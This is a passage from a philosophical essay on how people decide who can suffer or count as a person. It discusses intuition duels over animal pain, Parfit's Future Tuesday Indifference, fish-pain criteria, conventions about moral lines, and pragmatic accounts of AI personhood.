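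Dung points out that desires and preferences also have borderline cases, as does everything physical above the level of fundamental physics. A theory based on desire therefore has the same structure as conventionalism about sentience: people decide what counts as a desire and then find out who has one. They have less to decide, since whether a being has neurons no longer matters. But someone who objects to people deciding what counts as suffering has just as much reason to object to this.

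### Persons who feel nothing

Other philosophers look to more sophisticated abilities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar adopt John Rawls's account of what makes someone a full and equal member of society. According to Rawls, a person needs two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them because they are fair. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good for oneself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires feelings, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think current systems have these powers, and they expect future ones to have them only if somebody designs them to.

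Their account deals with Birch's bird. A bird that could reason about ethics as well as humans do would presumably have both moral powers, as would the humans it was thinking about, so neither could exclude the other because of its neurons.

The account also deliberately takes no side on whether a person must be able to feel. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about religion and philosophy, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that requiring sentience would bring such disagreements back in. Even people who agreed that all persons must be sentient would disagree about which machines are. If a critic says that nothing can want justice without feeling something, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can likewise reply that this is one contested theory of desire among several.

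But the account doesn't apply to hens. Rawls thought that animals lack the moral powers and fall outside justice, but that people still owe them compassion because animals have interests. So to know whether we owe an octopus compassion, we have to know whether it has interests, which brings us back to whether it can suffer or have desires. We can set sentience aside for an artificial person because we can use reasoning and planning as criteria instead, but most of the animals in dispute do little of either.

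Two other proposals have similar limits. Levy (2024) argues in *Consciousness ain't all that* that we should take seriously the view that moral status rests on functional properties, and that consciousness may add relatively little to it. He says that theories based on consciousness can't explain why members of different species seem to differ in moral status. A theory based on functional properties might explain this, but only once someone had specified which functions count and by how much. Mogensen, who bases moral standing partly on autonomy, notes that on some plausible views nothing can be autonomous without being conscious. If those views are right, a machine could be autonomous only if it was conscious, and N and F would give different answers about its autonomy too.

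Frankish would rather ask how to care about a creature, such as a hen or an octopus, than whether it counts. He imagines scientists mapping each animal's sensitivities and reactions along many dimensions, so that we could say how close its experiences are to ours in each respect. This approach fits well with what Kammerer says about desires, and it removes the worst feature of radical indeterminacy, that a single decision could admit or exclude nearly every animal at once. But Frankish accepts that we cannot learn from research how much weight to give another creature's suffering. The owner of the shrimp farm could agree with every detail of the map and still give his shrimp too little weight to change anything on the farm.

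## Whether people who draw different lines can settle the matter

Suppose the owner sells his shrimp farm, so he no longer gains anything by denying shrimp moral status. He still thinks shrimp don't suffer, and the campaigner who wants to protect them still thinks they do. The two people agree about how a shrimp's nervous system works, and both apply their criteria to every animal. The earlier arguments could show that someone had chosen a criterion for profit, but it isn't obvious how these two could settle an honest disagreement.

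### Intuition duels

Johnson calls disputes like this "intuition duels" in his 2017 criticism of the Foundational Research Institute. His example is Tomasik's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality. Both think that consciousness consists of certain computations. Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky is confident that they don't suffer at all, because they lack higher-order reasoning, such as thinking about their own thoughts. Johnson complains that their shared theory gives them no way to resolve the disagreement. If it can't settle whether monkeys and dogs suffer, he sees no chance that it can settle whether an artificial intelligence, a simulated brain or an alien does.

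The disagreement involves more than intuition, because Yudkowsky gives a reason for his view, which is that suffering requires the ability to think about one's own thoughts. Biologists can investigate which animals have this ability. Tomasik can ask why suffering should require it, and whether newborn babies, who presumably lack it too, feel nothing when they scream. Anyone on Yudkowsky's side would then have to revise the criterion or accept that newborns don't suffer, which most people find appalling. A determined person could still accept that, and the argument would end without agreement.

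Phenomenal realists can have the same kind of dispute. Two realists who disagree about octopuses both believe that one of them is wrong, but neither can observe an octopus's experience to find out which. Johnson thinks that a mathematical object could represent each experience exactly, and that the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant the experience is. If he were right, scientists might one day measure how an ant feels. But they could test the theory directly only against people's reports of their own feelings, and someone who doubts that ants feel anything would also doubt that the theory applies to them.

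### What views could converge on

Johnson reads Tomasik's appeal to empathy, non-discrimination and cognitive science as a hope that people's views will converge as evidence about the brain accumulates. He says views need something objective to make them converge on the truth. If so, Tomasik relies on an objective truth about suffering while denying that there is one. Johnson also doubts that views are converging. Tomasik and Muehlhauser seemed to him to become less certain the longer they tried to break consciousness down into simpler parts. They took this as a sign that moral value is complicated, but Johnson thinks it is exactly what would happen if consciousness were a real thing and trying to break it down were a mistake.

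People can come to agree even when there is no truth about the matter. Everyone in Britain drives on the left, though no fact about roads forced them to. People may also agree because they have similar sympathies and respond to the same evidence in similar ways. Such agreement would be enough to write a law, but it wouldn't show that the law was right, and Birch's reflective birds might agree just as firmly on something else.

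Researchers at the institute replied in the comments on Johnson's post. One doubted that suffering is impossible to define objectively, and was working on three papers that didn't assume it was. Another said that the institute had employed phenomenal realists. This researcher would be "totally eager" to leave the question of which computations count as suffering to a process of reflection specified in advance, and was more confident of choosing good advisers than of understanding consciousness unaided. People don't defer to advisers on mere preferences, such as which ice cream to like. Johnson warned that an organisation can keep its concern for suffering constant and still change its values if its definition of suffering drifts.

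Another commenter traced a concern with extreme suffering to a visceral feeling, but thought that people need arguments to work out what "suffering" means. After learning more about the world and the philosophy of mind, this commenter came to care a little about suffering in fundamental physics. The arguments changed where the commenter drew the line, and the feeling followed, though many people will think the arguments went wrong somewhere. Such reflection can narrow a disagreement between people who start from similar concerns, but it may do nothing for people who start from very different ones.

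### Pain on a Tuesday

Philosophers test this possibility with imaginary people who are perfectly consistent but care about strange things. David Hume claimed that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched need not be going against reason, because he thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers a more demanding theory, on which people have reason to do what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. He points out that someone might meet these conditions and still prefer the destruction of the world. A defender of the theory could reply that nobody who thinks clearly would want this. If that is true by definition, the defender has already judged the desire irrational, and if it is a prediction, it may be false.

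Parfit concludes that some desires are irrational in themselves, by which he means they are open to rational criticism. One of his examples is a person who wants to suffer great pain in the future, knowing he will hate it and that it won't benefit him.

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his own pain as other people do, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over moderate pain on the Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the Tuesday pain will hurt more. Parfit calls this pattern of concern arbitrary, because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to mind it less. The man treats like cases differently, even though he follows his rule without exception.

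Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), whose subtitle calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics". According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, the man's indifference ends at midnight, and he spends Tuesday bitterly regretting the operation he arranged. He is then in conflict with himself, almost as if a new person took over his body each week, and the earlier man seems to have wronged someone else.

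Or perhaps he remains indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy, and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and doesn't suffer from it as he does on other days. When we imagine him in this much detail, he seems odd but not obviously irrational.

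The blog post replies that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it was Tuesday. His preference therefore depends on how he experiences pain, not on the date. To separate the two, the post describes a machine that can make him suffer intensely on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Indy must choose between this and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

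This is a good reply to the story about Indy, but the post concludes only that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays intuitively seems as irrational as before. Someone who thinks reasons always depend on what a person cares about could find the man alarming and still deny that he has made a mistake, so the argument about Tuesdays also ends in conflicting intuitions.

### Leaving out everything with a shell

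Suppose a woman cares about suffering in every animal except those with external skeletons, such as shrimp, crabs, lobsters and insects. She has no money at stake and never makes an exception. As the machine in the blog post suggests, we could find out what her rule amounts to by describing an animal's nervous system and its reactions to injury without telling her whether it has a shell.

She might say that the animal matters if it reacts as a dog does, and that she had assumed animals with shells don't react that way. In that case she is like Indy, because she cares about the reactions and a biologist who knows about crabs can correct her. Or she might be moved by the description but stop caring as soon as she learns that the animal has a shell, like the man who ignores Tuesdays. People who exclude a class of animals usually offer some reason, so most of them are probably more like Indy,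 and evidence can change their minds.

The comparison with Tuesdays has its limits, however. The man's brain could be in the same state on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday, so even a conventionalist can say that the two pains are equally bad. A crab's nervous system is never exactly like a dog's, so the woman can always find another difference and say it is the one she cares about. The man also suffers the pain himself, while her indifference does her no harm. In this respect she is more like the ideally coherent Caligula whom philosophers discuss, who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun.

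Parfit's approach would let us say that the woman has a reason to care about the crab whether or not she wants to. A conventionalist could say this too, because it is a claim about reasons and doesn't require phenomenal facts. The conventionalist would then hold that people decide where to apply the word "suffering" but can be wrong about which processes deserve concern. Tomasik can't say this, because he thinks ethics comes down to what people care about. He can only try to change what the woman cares about.

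Phenomenal facts wouldn't be enough to persuade her either. The man who ignores Tuesdays knows how agony feels and still arranges it for himself on those days. The woman could also agree that crabs feel agony and say that it doesn't concern her. To tell her she was mistaken, a phenomenal realist would also have to claim that felt agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it.

### How demanding a test for fish pain should be

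People who argue about real animals tend to agree on much more. Gough lists what both sides accept in the scientific dispute over pain in fish. An injured fish can enter a state that helps it avoid damage, competes with its other motives and changes its behaviour for a long time. Painkillers reduce the effects of this state, and some fish will make a significant sacrifice to get them. Both sides also accept that if fish are conscious, this state is conscious and counts as pain, and people should treat fish differently. Yet they disagree about whether fish feel pain. Gough concludes that they disagree mainly about how similar to a human a fish has to be to count as feeling it.

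The biologist Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, who think there is good evidence of pain in fish, say their criteria reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. Gough points out that the criteria don't fit this explanation. The researchers don't require a fish to reflect on which actions are likely to hurt, even though that would help it avoid damage. But they do ask whether a fish will give something up to reach a painkiller, although this does nothing to prevent injury. Gough thinks this test makes sense if they want to know whether the state is bad for the fish over and above the damage. In his view, the researchers are already choosing the features that would make pain matter morally, and should do so openly.

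On this account, moral argument keeps the choice of criterion from being mere preference. A criterion for pain has to pick out what would make pain matter, and people can argue for and against proposals about what that is. Gough compares this to research on health and democracy, where researchers have to make moral judgements about what they are studying before they can measure it. He also recommends disciplined empathy, informed by careful observation of the animal and knowledge of how it works. He doesn't believe in fundamental moral properties that exist independently of minds, but he thinks moral claims can be literally true and that their truth doesn't depend on what people happen to believe.

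A phenomenal realist can explain the painkiller test more simply. People will give things up to get rid of feelings they hate, so a fish that gives something up for a painkiller probably has such a feeling. A scientist could use the test for this reason even if she cared nothing for fish. This explains what the scientists are doing at least as well. But a conventionalist can't use this explanation, because she doesn't believe in a further feeling behind the behaviour and the processes that produce it. She still has to say why giving something up for a painkiller should count when pulling away from a hook doesn't, and Gough's answer is a good one.

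Another objection is that his reasoning is circular, since people usually say that an animal has moral status because it is conscious. He answers that moral considerations might set the criterion for consciousness, while a particular fish's own states explain why it meets that criterion and what we owe it. His reasoning is not circular if these two explanations are about different things.

Gough is less clear about how much people decide. He says that in unsettled moral cases "the decision has simply yet to be made", but then compares such cases to a mountain that nobody has measured, and surveyors don't decide how high a mountain is. If the comparison is right, the owner and the campaigner are looking for an answer that already exists. If they instead have a decision to make, an objector will want to know whose decision counts.

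### What a convention can settle

Dougherty thinks the choice of where to draw the line can be everyone's. He imagines a neighbourhood with no rule about noisy parties. Noise is clearly acceptable at eight in the evening and clearly unacceptable at three in the morning, but it doesn't become wrong at any exact moment, and a party that goes on until half past eleven may be a borderline case. A host could choose a cutoff time arbitrarily, but her neighbours would have to live with it, and she couldn't give them a reason for choosing that time over another. They might also suspect her of favouring herself. Dougherty thinks this helps explain why people would rather toss a coin in such cases than let one person choose.

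Then a host called Jones happens to turn off her music at midnight, and other hosts follow her example. If the neighbours only put up with this, it remains unclear whether midnight is too late. But suppose they come to accept midnight as the custom, and everyone knows this. Dougherty argues that they have given up any complaint about noise before midnight and taken on an obligation to stop their own noise by then. The exact time is still arbitrary, but a host who carries on until one o'clock now wrongs her neighbours, whatever she would prefer.

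In much the same way, a community could adopt the practice of treating shrimp as able to suffer, and its members would no longer be free to follow their own criteria. But an unjust convention may have no such authority, and a convention has none over people who openly reject it, because the majority can't take on an obligation on behalf of the minority. The former owner would be bound if he agreed that a majority vote should settle such disputes, or perhaps if he had kept quiet when he could easily have objected. If he has argued against the convention from the start, it has the least authority over him, even though his disagreement made it necessary.

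An objector can also ask who people would owe this obligation to. Dougherty's example is a foetus at a stage when it is neither clearly a person nor clearly not one. Other people can't waive the foetus's claims, if it has any, just as they can't waive a hen's, so the most they can do in favour of abortion is agree not to punish it. They can also agree not to abort foetuses after a certain stage, but that doesn't settle what they owe the foetus itself.

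A convention to protect shrimp would therefore create real obligations, but people would owe them to one another, not to the shrimp. The shrimp would be like Kant's dog, which people have a reason not to hurt even if it doesn't matter for its own sake. Such a convention might satisfy the campaigner in practice, but it wouldn't show that a community can confer moral status by agreement.

The philosopher Henry Richardson gives communities more power. Cruft (2023) explains in *Moral powers and the moral community* that Richardson thinks that where valid moral norms leave it indeterminate what to do, the moral community's further efforts can help determine which actions are right. Richardson allows that morality may have a substantial core that nobody created, with the community working out the details. That core would limit what a community could decide about shrimp only if it included something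 about them, and the owner and the campaigner could also disagree about whether it does.

### Personhood as something societies confer

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies confer personhood rather than discover it. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, often conferred to solve practical problems. Maritime law allows a court to arrest and sell a ship whose owners are out of reach, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Societies can also divide up the bundle, so an AI system might be able to make contracts but not vote. The paper extends this account to moral personhood, which it argues depends on unwritten norms as legal personhood depends on written ones.

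They admit that such norms are "in a sense arbitrary", because people could have decided differently, but add that some or all of the people in a society may still strongly prefer one norm to another. One person's preference can't establish or abolish a norm. If a man decides that queues no longer apply to him, other people will still disapprove when he jumps one. People can also criticise a norm by showing what harm it does, or by appealing to other norms they accept. So the owner can't escape a rule protecting shrimp by redefining "suffering", and if the society has no such rule, the campaigner can use evidence of harm to argue for one.

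This shows that the result is more than one person's preference, but a critic can say it is still only many people's preference. Leibo and colleagues mention that Aristotle didn't regard women or slaves as persons who could take part in the moral and political life of the city. If a society confers personhood, his society seems to have made no mistake in withholding it from them. Leibo and colleagues would reject this conclusion, because they don't say that each society's norms are true for that society. They prefer not to talk about moral truth at all, and would criticise Greek norms using other norms, including our own.

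That is a reasonable way to criticise the distant past, but it is less useful to someone who disagrees with almost everyone around her. Leibo and colleagues hold that a theory is untenable if it implies that most people are irrational or immoral. They cite the hostile reaction to arguments for veganism as an example of how communities respond to such theories. By this standard, people in a society where nearly everyone approved of slavery should have rejected any theory that condemned them all. The campaigner for shrimp is in a similar position, since most people see nothing wrong with eating them.

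Leibo and colleagues also judge a way of assigning rights by how useful it is, which raises the question of whose interests count. They note that American soldiers risked their lives to protect bomb-disposal robots that they knew couldn't suffer. They expect such attachments to cause conflict between people, and suggest that policy should aim to reduce that conflict rather than attend to the machines' supposed feelings. If policy on shrimp followed the same approach, shrimp would get protection when enough people quarrelled about them. But Leibo and colleagues also grant that suffering is bad whoever suffers, that this gives a clear and non-arbitrary reason to prevent harm, and that the principle works well against cruelty on factory farms. They object only to making it the basis of every right and responsibility.

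Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base personhood on a system's own moral powers, not on society's recognition, so a society that refused to recognise a system with those powers would be making a mistake. They say that sentience demands moral consideration, while personhood commands respect. Their account protects a reasoning machine from an unfriendly majority, but it doesn't protect a shrimp, which lacks those powers.

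Leibo and colleagues accept that power will influence who gets recognised, and say their approach doesn't resolve struggles over recognition. Many women and enslaved people argued for their own recognition. Shrimp can't, so they would depend on the campaigner to persuade people like the former owner, starting from whatever he already thinks is bad about a dog's broken leg.
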